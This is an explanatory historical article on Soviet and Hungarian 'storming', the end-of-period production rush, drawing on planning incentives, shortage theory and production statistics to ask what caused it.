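# Shturmovshchina: the end-of-period rush in Soviet industry and what it shows about targets

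## How Soviet factories were planned, paid and supplied

Shturmovshchina, usually translated as "storming", was the rush in Soviet factories to reach the planned output in the last days of a month, quarter or year, followed by a slack start to the next one. It took hold during the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, and lasted roughly as long as central planning did. Writers on targets sometimes cite it as an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, or of the closely related Campbell's law.

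A storming factory typically turned out little in the first days of the month. Materials and tools were late, and there seemed to be plenty of time, so work slowed or the foremen moved people to other jobs until the deliveries came. As the end of the month approached, the factory's superiors pressed the management, and the management pressed the workers. Some materials had still not arrived, so workers stayed for overtime, used substitutes, improvised missing tools and got the goods out in time to count toward the month's plan, often in poor condition. The pressure ended on the first of the next month, and the first week was slack while people recovered from the rush and deliveries again ran late.

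The Russian word *shturm*, borrowed from the German *Sturm*, means an assault on a fortress. The ending *-ovshchina* makes it a noun for a habit or state of affairs, generally a bad one, so the Russian term expresses a disapproval that the English "storming" does not. Military language was common during the industrialisation drive. *Answering for Bacchanalia* (Black 2002), a history of the tractor programme at Leningrad's Putilov works, cites the Bolshevik conviction that there were "no fortresses the party could not overtake". Grigory Ordzhonikidze, who ran the state inspectorate (Rabkrin), announced that he would declare war on the country's economic administration.

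### Who set the plan

The state owned Soviet factories. The party leadership and the State Planning Commission (Gosplan, founded in 1921) decided what the country should produce, and ministries divided the work among their factories. In the 1920s, the Supreme Economic Council did this through groups of factories called trusts. Factory directors received orders through this chain and sent reports back up it. The plan had the force of law.

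Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, asks why anyone in such a chain of command obeyed at all. Factory reports were the weak point, because a director knew far more about the factory's machines than the officials above did and had every reason to call the target too high and the supplies too small. People at every level haggled over both. Officials responded by splitting work into short stages, releasing money in instalments and checking progress often, so that a manager had less time to slack or cheat before someone noticed. Monthly plans served the same purpose, but they also gave the factory twelve deadlines a year when it might have had one.

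In principle, a factory's monthly plan was its yearly plan divided by twelve. The government ordered 3,000 tractors from Putilov for the economic year 1928/29 (October to September), or 250 a month, against about 100 a month the year before. But monthly quotas could rise during the year. Putilov's was 600 tractors in both December 1929 and January 1930, and it had reached 1,150 by May. The Supreme Economic Council wanted to go further and break factory plans into five-day blocks, so that every worker would begin the day knowing that day's quota. According to Black, the shops found these plans especially hard to draw up, because each breakdown or late delivery from another shop made the figures out of date.

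### What counted as output

Factories had targets in physical units, such as tractors, and a target in roubles that added everything together. Kushnirsky, who spent almost fourteen years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine before emigrating, explains in *Soviet Planning* that until 1965 the main rouble indicator was the gross value of output, which included goods the factory had started but not finished. A factory could therefore meet its plan while completing too few products, provided that it built up enough unfinished ones. Managers also learned to give a low estimate of unfinished goods when the plan was being drawn up and a high one when they reported results, and the difference gave them a reserve.

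Under that rule a factory could, in theory, reach its rouble target without rushing to finish anything. Unfinished work could also be counted towards a target set in tractors, even though a farm cannot use a tractor without an engine. Halfway through 1929/30, Putilov reported 39.3 per cent of its yearly tractor plan, including machines that had not yet been assembled.

In October 1965 the government changed the main indicator to sales revenue, so goods had to be sold to count. The resolution announcing the reform included an admission that plan targets had steered factories towards quantity and that the penalties for late delivery and poor quality were too weak. "Reaching the plan" could therefore mean rather different things before and after that date, and rushing to finish goods made more sense under some definitions than under others.

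### The 100 per cent line

Whatever the indicator, a factory was judged at the end of the plan period on whether it had met its plan. In December 1929 the party's Central Committee approved a reorganisation of industry that made funding depend on this result. Each factory was to have a fixed sum to spend, and the industrial banks were to withhold funds for wages and extra expenses until it proved that it had completed the plan. Putting the rule into practice took longer than the decree suggests. Putilov's director promised to adopt the new accounting by 1 April 1930, but in late May writers for the factory newspaper were complaining that it was still "in the director's briefcase".

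Harrison writes that in the first years of the drive, the leadership tried to run industry on low wages, which led to widespread shirking. From 1931 it added extra payments for those who did as the plan required. One of these was the plan-fulfilment bonus, which managers and staff received for reaching the planned output. The bonus favoured the higher ranks, which mattered for storming because the people who could order overtime had the most to gain from meeting the plan.

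A manager who missed the target could lose income or the job, and under Stalin could be sent to a labour camp. Officials could not easily observe effort, however, and in the 1930s and 1940s output depended so much on accidents of supply and machinery that penalties for supposed shirking were almost random.

To illustrate the effect of a threshold with invented numbers, suppose a director earns 1,000 roubles a month, plus a 300-rouble bonus if the factory makes at least 100 units. At 99 units, the director gets no bonus.

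| Units made in the month (invented) | Director's pay in roubles |
|---|---|
| 96 | 1,000 |
| 98 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,300 |

The director earns 300 roubles for going from 98 units to 100 but nothing for going from 96 to 98, although customers receive two more units in either case. If the 300 roubles were paid as 3 roubles per unit instead, each pair of units would earn 6 roubles, and the director would have no particular reason to care about the last pair. Under the threshold, a director who has 70 units with two days left, and no hope of reaching 100, also gains nothing by struggling to 80.

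### Taut plans and late parts

None of this would matter much to a factory that could reach 100 units by the twentieth of the month. But Soviet plans were often taut, set so close to capacity, or so far beyond it, that any disruption threatened them. The Putilov works, for example, made a little over 1,000 tractors in 1927/28. Its director, Vasilii Grachev, told the Supreme Economic Council that even 2,500 was impossible for the following year. The government insisted on 3,000, and to general surprise the factory produced 3,050. It is uncertain how much of the work partner factories did and how good the tractors were.

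Grachev's success led to a target of 10,000 tractors for 1929/30. His earlier objections now looked timid, so he could hardly object again. Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party chief, admitted that he could not prove 10,000 was technically possible, but still called it a minimum. In January 1930, three months into the economic year, the target rose to 12,000. The manager of the tractor shop said he could list what was impossible about the programme for 10,000.

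Supply problems accounted for much of what was impossible. Two years earlier the tractor shop had received equipment for 5,000 tractors a year, but the foundry and forge that supplied it could support only 1,200. Some of the new machines had come without their cutting tools, and others were rusting in the yard because the shop had no room for them. Outside suppliers also fell short. In the spring of 1930 the Znamia Truda factory delivered slightly more than a quarter of the engine blocks it had promised, and over 40 per cent of those were defective.

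Putilov's targets were extreme even for the period, but unreliable supply was widespread, partly because of how officials planned it. High-level plans set aggregate quantities, and ministries had to negotiate among themselves over which particular goods would go where. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, use state and party files to examine how officials planned industrial materials by year and by quarter in the 1930s. A factory with a monthly target needed its steel in a particular week, which a quarterly allocation did not specify. Directors filled the gaps through unofficial deals. Harrison notes that the authorities tended to overlook such deals when they served the plan, and were harsher on managers who had enriched themselves.

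The end-of-month rush therefore has two possible causes. A target with a threshold gives managers a reason to push hardest just before output is counted, even if they have plenty of parts in stock. Shortages cause idle days and bursts of work even where there is no monthly target, because people can only work when parts arrive. These bursts can fall in the last week of the month if suppliers are also rushing to meet their own monthly plans, since their parts then come out at the end of the month too. Without that link, shortages would not explain the timing.

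### Shock work and the Putilov summer of 1930

Storming was related to shock work, which the party encouraged. In 1929 the party revived a civil war term, shock workers (*udarniki*, from *udar*, a blow), for people who exceeded their planned quotas. *Shock Workers*, an essay by the historian Lewis Siegelbaum in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes how brigades of workers took on targets above the plan and challenged other brigades to match them. Those who did well appeared on public honour boards and had better access to canteens, housing, scarce goods and holiday vouchers. According to official statistics, 29 per cent of industrial workers were in the movement by the end of 1929, and 65 per cent a year later.

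The title of shock worker meant little when most workers held it. Many of the competitions took place mainly on paper, and some managements used them to get round the legal ban on compulsory overtime, which helped when they were behind on the month's plan. Siegelbaum uses "storming" in a looser sense than the month-end rush, for the short spells of extra physical effort that went with shock work, and judges them poorly suited to complex production. The campaigns made working in all-out bursts respectable, but the monthly deadline needs a separate explanation.

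Both were present at Putilov, where the tractor shop was in trouble for most of 1929/30. By 28 January it had made only 350 of the 600 tractors due that month, and it often needed two weeks of the following month to complete a quota. In May it fell 201 tractors short of its target of 1,150. In early June the political police arrested the factory's technical director, the head of the tractor department and several engineers for "wrecking", the charge for deliberate sabotage. The June programme also quickly fell behind, and Black writes that "only storming efforts in the last week saved the monthly plan".

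The shop fell behind schedule again in the first few days of July and, despite last-ditch efforts, ended the month 544 tractors short. A slow start right after a storm fits the monthly cycle. However, Black's account does not give daily output, and the shop had also been behind in the first days of May and June, so missing parts may have contributed as much to the July delay as tired workers did.

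Grachev and the new head of the tractor department wrote to the newspaper *Leningradskaia pravda*, blaming imported machinery that had come late and was hard to install, a lack of skilled workers, and suppliers who had not delivered. The editors answered that the management should have planned for these problems. Grachev lost his post in September, when the factory had built slightly more than 70 per cent of the 12,000 tractors. Eighteen shop managers and department heads lost theirs too. Experienced directors were scarce, so the Supreme Economic Council sent Grachev to run the new tractor factory in Stalingrad.

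## What managers and economists reported

Grachev was defending his job when he wrote to *Leningradskaia pravda*, which limited what he could admit. People who had left the country had fewer reasons to be careful. In 1950 and 1951, American researchers interviewed hundreds of them for the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, which the US Air Force commissioned. Joseph Berliner, then a graduate student in economics, spent seven months in Germany among displaced persons, people whom the war had left outside their own country. His *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) combined interviews with published Soviet material.

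Harvard Library has put 707 of the project's interview transcripts online. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Studies Soviet Social System* (1953) reports that more than 600 people gave interviews and over 2,800 filled in questionnaires. Kluckhohn and Bahry's *Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, 1950-1951* (1992) explains that the interviewers also asked about schooling, government and everyday life. Only some of the people who took part could speak about running a factory, so the totals don't show how many described storming to Berliner.

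### Storming among other habits

In Berliner's account, storming was one of several habits that helped managers meet a taut plan when supplies were unreliable. Managers also kept more workers, materials and machine capacity than they needed on an ordinary day. They preferred easily made products to the ones customers wanted. They worked hard to find supplies, often through agents called *tolkachi* ("pushers"), who used personal connections, or *blat*, to get materials from other factories.

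These habits supported one another. A lathe operator who was surplus on the tenth of the month allowed the shop to run an extra shift on the twenty-eighth. If a *tolkach* came back with a crate of missing bearings, the factory could finish a yard full of work in progress within days. If it was still short of its target in tonnes or roubles, it could close the gap with whatever was quickest to make. A manager without reserves or contacts could order overtime and still have no parts to assemble.

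Hoarding also made the shortages worse, since factories stockpiled steel that others were waiting for. The historian Don Filtzer describes a similar cycle with labour in *Labor discipline and the decline of the soviet system* (2010). He writes that managers kept a permanent surplus of workers to get through the rush periods, which helped to make labour scarce everywhere. Workers who could easily find another job were hard to discipline. Their slow work and defective parts disrupted production, so the factory needed its surplus workers again in the next plan period. If Filtzer is right, storming helped create the conditions that made it necessary.

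### Exiles and newspapers as witnesses

The researchers knew their informants might be biased. An earlier report in The Harvard Crimson (1951) describes émigrés who hoped to enter the United States and thought answers favourable to American policy would help. Others sincerely disliked the Soviet Union, and some were afraid to talk, as Berliner also found. The project promised confidentiality and kept no names, which may have reduced the fear and the flattery, but confidentiality could not make exiles representative of the people who had stayed.

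An informant who wanted to please an American interviewer had a reason to exaggerate the chaos of Soviet industry, but much less reason to invent a particular monthly rhythm or a manager's way of hiding spare materials. Memory may also have distorted the accounts. The informants had left the Soviet Union during or after the war, so they were mostly recalling the factories of the 1930s and 1940s, some of them ten years or more later.

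Berliner's published sources had the opposite loyalties but described the same practices, which lends the accounts some support. But the Soviet authorities chose which failings the press publicised, and the British economist Alec Nove warned in 1956 that a catalogue of press complaints could give a comforting but false picture of Soviet industry. A burst of criticism might mean that a branch of industry had got worse, or that the leadership had started a campaign to improve it or wanted to discredit the minister. Nove added that Western firms would also look less efficient if newspapers could print their private affairs.

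Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Product Mix*, quote Nove's warning at length and accept most of it, but call it "in a sense too strong". They thought Soviet industry had generally put quantity before quality and that its goods were generally worse than Western ones, although many products of heavy and military industry had caught up. The two positions are compatible, because Nove objected to drawing conclusions from the number of complaints, and Soviet goods could be worse on average even if the complaints didn't show by how much.

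For storming, too, the interviews and the press explain well why a manager would do it and how. They cannot show whether a third of factories stormed or nearly all of them, or what share of a month's output came in the last ten-day period (Soviet-type statistics divided each month into three).

### What an indicator leaves out

Berliner's managers were responding to a target, and Nove asked what was wrong with the targets themselves. A "success indicator" was a figure by which a factory's superiors judged it, such as tonnes of steel or roubles of output. Nove (1958) argues in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* that any single indicator encourages managers to serve it at the expense of whatever it omits. In the usual illustration, a nail factory does best by making a few heavy nails if its plan is in tonnes, and many small ones if its plan is in numbers of nails. This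 is target distortion, a change in behaviour that, even without any falsification, improves the measured result at the expense of what the measure was meant to serve.

Premier Nikolai Bulganin gave some real figures in a speech of July 1955, which Nutter and colleagues quote. In 1954 the Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy beat its plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons. It also fell short on several products within that plan:

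| Rolled metal, 1954 | Result against plan, in tons |
|---|---|
| All products together | +173,000 |
| Special steel sections | −155,000 |
| Rolled wire | −85,000 |
| Rolled wheels | −25,000 |

The three shortfalls total 265,000 tons, so the ministry's other rolled products must have exceeded their plans by 438,000 tons. The special sections were already scarce. Bulganin had similar complaints about the ministries that made machine tools, heavy machinery and electrical equipment, all of which had exceeded their overall plans while falling short on important items.

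The same thing happened inside factories. Filtzer describes workers on individual piece rates who exceeded their personal targets whether or not the next shop needed the parts. The faster workers added to stockpiles of parts that nobody could assemble because other parts were missing. Shop managers also favoured whatever was easiest to produce. A factory could therefore be busy for three weeks, with every worker above quota, and still have to search for missing parts in the fourth week.

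Nove's argument is about indicators in general, and storming is one application of it. A monthly total doesn't record when each unit was made. A hundred tractors finished on the thirtieth count as much as a hundred spread evenly over the month, although the even spread is better for the workers and the factory's machines, and probably for the tractors. The total also leaves out much of what a customer would notice about quality, so a manager who is short of time can save some by letting quality fall.

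Each indicator added to cover what the existing ones miss has to be checked, and may conflict with the others. A factory told to improve quality and cut costs in the same month still has to decide which matters more. The Supreme Economic Council tried to measure timing with five-day plans, but Putilov's shops could not keep them up to date. The scale of the task made this worse. Nove (1992), in *An Economic History of the USSR*, compares the country's politicians to "the board of directors of the great firm USSR Ltd". Such a board could judge its thousands of factories only through summaries, which always left something out.

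### Shortage as a cause of its own

The Hungarian economist János Kornai began with a similar complaint about targets but later put more weight on the system around them. Hungary had adopted Soviet-type planning after the war, and Kornai studied its light industry from the inside while the system was still running. He found many books that described Hungarian planning as their writers wished it to be. In *Over-centralization of economic management*, Kornai (1957) set out to describe how it actually worked. Ministry departments drew up the factories' yearly plans with little detailed calculation of what was needed, and each factory's manager, chief engineer and head of planning took almost no part.

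This differs from the haggling over targets that Harrison found in the Soviet Union, although a plan made without the factory's knowledge could be just as hard to carry out. Kornai acknowledged that his study was biased, since he deliberately looked for contradictions and did not try to balance successes against failures. It is therefore no better than Berliner's interviews for judging how often things went wrong. According to its publisher, the full English version, *Overcentralization in economic administration* (Kornai, 1959), was the first book by an East European published in the West that openly criticized central planning.

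Twenty years later Kornai offered a more general theory. The physical resources a firm can get, the demand for its goods, and its budget can each limit how much it produces. *Resource-Constrained Versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (Kornai, 1979) classifies economies by which limit firms usually reach first. Firms in a demand-constrained economy run out of buyers first, while those in a resource-constrained economy, such as the classical socialist one, run out of materials, parts or labour when they could still sell more.

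A socialist firm stays in this position because its budget constraint is soft. Kornai calls a budget constraint "soft" if the state covers a firm's losses almost automatically, and "hard" if a firm that overspends has to bear the consequences. A firm with a soft budget has little reason to limit what it orders, so its demand for inputs is nearly insatiable. In Kornai's hydraulic analogy, firms together pump the slack out of the economy, so when a delivery fails to arrive, no other supplier has spare stock to sell.

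Kornai's theory is about chronic shortage rather than the monthly calendar, but it explains why parts would be late even under a sensible indicator. It also suggests why the cost of a rush did little to discourage one, since a director can afford overtime if the state will cover the losses. A planner might look for a better indicator to solve the problem Nove described, but if Kornai is right, the shortages, the hoarding and much of the irregular work would remain.

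Hungary later provided a partial test. From 1 January 1968, its reform ended commands to firms and had them deal with one another largely through the market. Kornai lists the 1959 book among the first proposals for such a change. Yet in the 1979 article, a decade into the reform, Kornai still reported tens of thousands of Hungarians waiting for a telephone or a car, and counted disturbances in the supply of materials among the problems of a socialist economy. Shortage evidently continued after the commands ended, which supports Kornai on shortage but does not settle whether the month-end rush continued too. Bródy, a colleague at the same institute, studied the rush directly in *A hó végi hajrá és gazdasági mechanizmusunk* ("The end-of-month rush and our economic mechanism") and located it more in the finishing of goods than in production itself.

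### Damage to goods, workers and machines

The tractors from the early drive were often bad. Nutter and colleagues reproduce a 1933 account of thirty tractors that the Putilov works sent to a single tractor station. One tractor went back for an overhaul within four days, and eleven could not start work. Stalingrad, where Grachev had gone as director, sent thirty-two tractors to a station in Azerbaijan, and thirty of them had leaking radiator pipes.

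In July 1940 the government made producing defective or incomplete goods a crime equivalent to wrecking, punishable by five to eight years in prison, but the problem persisted. In December 1956 *Pravda* reported that inspectors had rejected 28 per cent of one model of tractor built at Stalingrad in the first nine months of that year. The Ministry of Agriculture's receiving agents had sent back more than 15 per cent of the machinery intended for tractor stations and collective farms. Tractors had been a priority since the 1920s, so these cases complicate Nove's view that shoddy hotel door handles were no guide to the quality of locomotives and machine tools because "door handles have no priority".

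It is much harder to say how many of these defects came from storming, because none of the figures shows when in the month factories built the faulty machines. The 1933 account blames poor raw materials, and Nove pointed to half-trained former peasants, who would have spoiled a good deal of work under any system. Complaints about shoes, dyes and farm machinery were already common in 1927/28, before the first five-year plan began. But Nutter and colleagues find that quality generally fell when pressure to increase output was greatest and recovered somewhat in the mid-1930s, when plans became more realistic. This fits the idea that haste spoils work, but it compares years rather than weeks. Defect rates for each ten-day period would be better evidence.

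Filtzer writes that workers made up for slack periods with massive overtime, including work on their days off. Much of this overtime was forced, even though compulsory overtime was illegal. The slack periods were not necessarily restful, as workers searched the factory for tools, corrected other people's defective parts and adapted jobs to metal of the wrong size or hardness. Soviet workers said that a steady pace, even a fast one, was often less tiring than stopping and starting. Stoppages could also cut their earnings, although they could often persuade the shop management to make up the loss.

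There is less evidence about the effect on machines. Filtzer mentions frequent breakdowns and notes that the government gave up an experiment with round-the-clock working, begun in 1928 and 1929, partly because it wore out the equipment. Running machines through the last nights of every month presumably wore them out too, though to a lesser extent.

### Storming after the reforms

Managers in the 1980s still stormed, hoarded and relied on personal contacts much as Berliner's informants had, with some changes in form. By then, however, the terror had ended, and workers had been free to leave their jobs since 1956. The 1965 reform had made sales the main indicator, and Premier Alexei Kosygin's report introducing it, *On Improving Industrial Management*, had promised to abolish excessive regulation of enterprises and make more use of profit, bonuses and credit.

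Storming therefore cannot have depended on fear of the camps, though that fear may have added to it under Stalin. Sales targets could produce it as well as gross output targets, because they also fell due on a date. But the persistence of storming does not show how much was due to deadlines and how much to shortages, because the reforms left both in place. In August 1984 the Soviet management journal EKO (1984) ran a set of articles on a plant it presented as a model of stable production and deliveries, and described stronger delivery discipline as a cornerstone of economic improvement. Late deliveries have many causes, but its editors evidently still considered a factory's steady deliveries worth reporting.

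Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms made enterprises cover more of their costs, including wages, from their own revenue. According to Filtzer, the reformers expected this to encourage investment in labour-saving equipment. But because goods were scarce and large producers had few competitors, enterprises found they could earn more by cutting output and raising prices.

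## What production statistics show about the cause

Hungarian production statistics bear on two questions that interviews and press complaints could not settle: how much of a month's output came in its last ten days, and whether deadlines or shortages contributed more to the rush. In January 1955 the Institute of Economics began to study how evenly Hungarian industry worked, and Bródy published the first results in the summer of 1956.

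The Central Statistical Office collected output in physical units for each ten-day period. From its 1955 reports Bródy worked out how far output fell, on average, between the last ten days of one month and the first ten of the next:

| Product, 1955 | Average fall in output, per cent |
|---|---|
| Lorries | 76.0 |
| Motorcycles | 72.6 |
| Rolled metal | 32.0 |
| Coal | 4.7 |
| Pig iron | 2.2 |

All thirteen products on the full list fell on average, though individual months varied widely and some showed no fall. The Ministry of Metallurgy and Engineering also totalled the value of its factories' finished output for the first half of 1955. On average, 20 per cent of the plan came in the first ten days of the month, 27 per cent in the second ten and 55 per cent in the final period. An even pace would have put about a third in each. The printed figures add up to 102, perhaps because they are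 shares of the plan and the factories slightly exceeded it.

### Steady mills, uneven deliveries

The fall was small for pig iron and enormous for lorries. Bródy thought this had much to do with where in the process the statisticians measured. They counted pig iron close to the furnace that made it, but a lorry only when it was complete. A tube factory had figures for both ends of the process:

| Wagonloads a day, 1955 | First ten days | Second ten days | Third ten days |
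|---|---|---|---|
| Tube rolled | 50.1 | 50.25 | 50.3 |
| Tube finished | 28.1 | 32.8 | 49 |

The mills rolled less than half a per cent more at the end of the month than at the beginning, while finished output rose by 74 per cent. Spinning and weaving mills also ran evenly. Electricity use, a rough measure of activity across industry, varied by only a few per cent within the month. The rush therefore consisted mainly of assembling, packing and dispatching goods that were already well into production.

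Despite these averages, the rush was hard on people in the finishing shops. Bródy had no overall figures for overtime yet, but writes that some workers did staggering amounts of it, some of it illegal. Directors and chief engineers usually spent the last night of the month in the factory.

### How one rush led to the next

To explain how the tube factory could finish so much more without rolling more, Bródy simplified it to two workshops supplied by the same mills. A finishing shop turned raw tube into gas and steam pipe within one shift. A cold-drawing shop put the rest through another 20 to 30 operations, which took about a week.

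Suppose a machine breaks down or steel comes late, and with ten days left in the month the factory may miss its plan. Tube that enters the cold-drawing shop in the final week cannot count towards this month's output, so the managers send more of the raw tube to the finishing shop. Workers there, with overtime and a few borrowed hands, turn it into pipe before the deadline. The factory meets its plan, but the cold-drawing shop begins the next month short of tube. The mills have to send it extra tube until it catches up, which leaves the finishing shop short as well. People are tired, those who worked overtime take their time off, and the next deadline is weeks away. By the last ten days the factory is behind again, even if nothing else has gone wrong.

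An invented example shows why the shortfall persists. A factory's mills roll 1,000 tubes in each ten-day period. Half go into quick products, which the factory finishes in the same period, and half into slow ones, which it finishes in the next. The plan is 3,000 finished tubes a month. In mid-January the factory loses 200 quick tubes to a breakdown. At the end of January and every later month, the managers switch 200 tubes from slow products to quick ones.

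| Tubes finished (invented) | First ten days | Second ten days | Third ten days | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| February | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| March | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |

From February the mills roll 1,000 tubes in every period and nothing breaks down, yet the factory storms every month because it borrows 200 tubes from the next. To stop, it would have to make 200 extra tubes or report 2,800 for one month, and at 2,800 the managers would lose their bonus.

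Hungarian factories called this "robbing" the work in progress. In engineering works, if the assembly shop lacked a few parts for the machines it still needed, the other shops made those parts first, sometimes one at a time, and broke off longer runs to do so. Every interruption meant setting up the machine tools again, so the average part took longer to make.

Factories that made machines in small batches could build the monthly wave into their schedules. For a factory making 600 machines a year, a planning textbook that Bródy quotes recommended starting a batch of 50 once a month rather than a batch of 30 every two and a half weeks. The textbook's reason was that this was more convenient for production, but Bródy thought the convenience was in meeting the plan.

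An oil well or a blast furnace offers few such opportunities, which would explain why output of crude oil and pig iron hardly fell. But Bródy had studied mainly metallurgy and engineering, and extended the explanation to the rest of industry with less evidence.

### June 1950

Hungary also allows a comparison over time. At the end of 1949 the new National Economic Council took charge of the economy and began to follow Soviet practice. A decree of May 1950 made the bonuses of managers and technical staff depend on the monthly production plan. The new rules first applied in June, and finished output later became the main measure used to set the bonus.

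Bródy examined daily figures for industrial electricity use and found that a monthly wave became general in June 1950. It grew in 1951, peaked in 1952, fell below its 1951 level in the next two years and was growing again in 1955. Newspaper coverage is consistent with the June 1950 date. Bródy found no sign of the problem in print between 1946 and June 1950. On 2 July, a report on the new Csepel car factory mentioned that the assembly shop complained that parts arrived all at once at the end of the month. A week later, an article described slack starts and feverish finishes at a shipyard and treated them as sabotage. The few earlier rushes Bródy could trace, including one in coal mining in the winter of 1946–47, had followed strong bonuses for quantity.

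If a lack of stocks had caused the rush, the rush should have started sooner, because factories had already run their stocks down by 1949. From then until 1955, stocks barely changed relative to turnover, while the rush appeared, grew, eased and grew again. Bródy suspected that tauter plans made the rush worse once it existed, but left that for further research.

The timing is good evidence that the bonus caused the rush, but the government made other changes around the same time. It introduced a new way of breaking down plans, criminal penalties for offences against the planned economy, controls on wage funds and norms for stocks. Any of these could have added to the pressure at the end of the month. Bródy also left out the detailed data for lack of space, so readers cannot check how sharply the electricity wave began. The wave must have been small, because electricity use varied by only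 a few per cent.

### Bonuses for a steady pace

In 1952 the government again used bonuses tied to plans, this time to end the rush. It encouraged factories to reward staff for keeping to ten-day plans, and some factories paid bonuses every ten days. But these plans set only 15 to 20 per cent of the month's output for the first ten days, so a factory could earn the bonus and still rush at the end of the month. Bródy saw no noticeable improvement. In November a new decree dropped the ten-day conditions and made half of the bonus depend on the quarterly plan, after which the monthly rush continued and a quarterly one began.

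In July 1955 the Ministry of Metallurgy and Engineering introduced rules that rewarded only fulfilment of the quarterly plan, a change Bródy approved of. Within weeks the ministry was again discussing how to make output steadier, and the ten-day conditions came back. One of its directorates told all its factories, whatever they made, that staff would lose half their bonus if they missed their ten-day plans. The three ten-day plans added up to the monthly plan, so the monthly plan became compulsory again in practice. Officials would not lower the monthly total, but they gave factories wide latitude in dividing it. Splits of 25, 31 and 44 per cent were not unusual, so the bonus for steady work was helping to keep output uneven.

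These failures are evidence against the idea that managers simply needed a stronger incentive to work evenly. They do not show what would have happened without periodic bonuses, because Hungary had not tried removing them. Yugoslavia had stopped tying personal rewards to periodic reports, and in August 1950 the newspaper *Borba* reported that the country's changes in management were beginning to even out production. This report is weak evidence because the newspaper was praising a new government policy.

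### Idle capacity and bad management

Most officials blamed the factories. In February 1941 Nikolai Patolichev told the Soviet party's Eighteenth Conference that a factory able to complete 40 to 50 per cent of its monthly programme in the last ten days, but only 15 to 20 per cent in the earlier periods, was not working at full capacity. On this view, the factory could sustain its peak output all month if its managers organised it properly. In the 1950s Hungarian statisticians still used the unevenness of output to measure unused reserves.

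In the main report to the conference, *О задачах партийных организаций в области промышленности и транспорта* ("On the tasks of party organisations in industry and transport"), Malenkov (1941) placed the blame higher up. He accused the commissariats, as ministries were then called, of managing their factories by correspondence. One urgent order for electrical equipment from Kharkov, due on 10 November 1940, passed from desk to desk until an official filed it away on the due date. *Pravda*'s editorial on the report listed storming among the sources of waste and reported that 33,000 metal-cutting machine tools stood idle in eight commissariats.

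Bródy agreed that many factories were badly organised but thought this a poor explanation for a rush that occurred in every branch of industry at the same time. He compared it to reproaching a sick man during an epidemic for not looking after himself. If bad organisation were the cause, sulphuric acid works, where output fell by only 3.7 per cent after the end of the month, would also have to be far better organised than motorcycle factories.

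The tube factory shows what is wrong with Patolichev's inference. Its finished output was about 70 per cent of the tube it put into production, so 50 wagonloads a day could supply roughly 35 finished ones. It finished 49 a day in the last ten days by using up tube from earlier in the month. However good its management, the factory could not have kept up that rate all month without rolling far more tube.

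Comparable Soviet figures come from Lithuania. Grigas (1964), in *Tarybų Lietuvos odinės avalynės įmonių gamybos ritmingumo analizė* ("An analysis of the rhythm of production in Soviet Lithuania's leather footwear enterprises"), followed one line or workshop in each of three shoe factories through January and October 1962. Grigas used packing lists because the central warehouses sometimes had no room, and shoes then entered their books later than the factory had made them. Averages of the daily figures for each ten-day period look like this:

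| Output as a percentage of plan, 1962 | First ten days | Second ten days | Third ten days | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raudonasis Spalis, January | 37 | 98 | 101 | 82.4 |
| Raudonasis Spalis, October | 97 | 89 | 95 | 93.3 |
| Elnias, January | 96 | 93 | 97 | 100.1 |
| Elnias, October | 91 | 97 | 109 | 102.0 |
| Eidukevičius, January | 98 | 91 | 95 | 94.6 |
| Eidukevičius, October | 91 | 100 | 119 | 103.2 |

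The monthly totals for Elnias include overtime that the daily figures leave out. In January its workshop reached 100.1 per cent only by working two Sundays, one of them the 28th.

Elnias and Eidukevičius both showed a clear rush in October, when they met their plans. None of the three cases where a line missed its plan by more than 5 per cent showed a strong finish. Managers who expect to miss a 100 per cent threshold have little reason to rush, which could explain this pattern. But a late surge also helps a line meet its plan, so the pattern could arise without anyone giving up. There are also only six cases. Even the steeper of the two October rushes, from 91 to 119, is mild compared with the Hungarian engineering figures. A pair of shoes took only two or three days to make, so there was little unfinished work to run down.

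Grigas treated uneven output as an unused reserve, much as Patolichev had. At Raudonasis Spalis in January, 22 of the 50 shifts beat their schedule by a total of 1,284 pairs. Grigas calculated that the line would have reached 104.57 per cent of its plan if the other 28 had kept to theirs. This assumes that the fast shifts would have been as fast anyway, but some of them may have been using parts that slower shifts had left. On 19, 20 and 22 January the first shift made 77 per cent of its plan or less, while the second shift on the same line made between 107 and 123 per cent. Grigas blamed incomplete stocks of cut parts and careless distribution of them between shifts.

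The line had idle capacity earlier that month, when it stood still for three days and made less than half its planned output on two others. Grigas put the loss over those five days at about 4,300 pairs. Patolichev's explanation fits stoppages like this better than it fits the end-of-month peak. But the stoppages themselves still have to be explained, and Grigas noted that excessively taut plans often caused irregular work.

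### Shortage without a calendar

Kornai's theory explains why parts would be scarce throughout such an economy. *Productivity Paralysis and the Complexity Problem* (Banerjee and Spagat, 1988) gives a formal model of how they could be scarce even when ministries produced plenty in total. In the model, each ministry makes many goods and tries to maximise their total output. It can choose a method that raises average output but makes the supply of each good less predictable, because a surplus of one good makes up for a shortage of another in the total. A factory that needs its inputs in fixed proportions cannot substitute one for another, so the scarcest input limits what it can make.

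If deliveries of each of N inputs vary independently and evenly between a low of a and a high of b, the smallest delivery averages a + (b − a)/(N + 1). In an invented example, a ministry can supply either between 60 and 140 units of each good, averaging 100, or between 80 and 110, averaging 95. It will choose the first because the average is higher. A factory that needs three inputs from three such ministries can expect to make 80 units, compared with 87.5 under the steadier method. With nine inputs the figures are 68 and 83, so more complicated products suffer more. Banerjee and Spagat add that buyers in a planned economy had almost no power to make suppliers more reliable, whereas a Western producer could pay extra for steady deliveries.

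The model does not include months, so it cannot explain why shortages should lead to a rush on the thirtieth rather than the twelfth. Bródy combined the two explanations, arguing that periodic reporting and the bonuses attached to it caused the rush, while a lack of reserves allowed it to spread. A factory with enough spare parts can absorb a supplier's delay, but one without them passes the delay on to its own customers.

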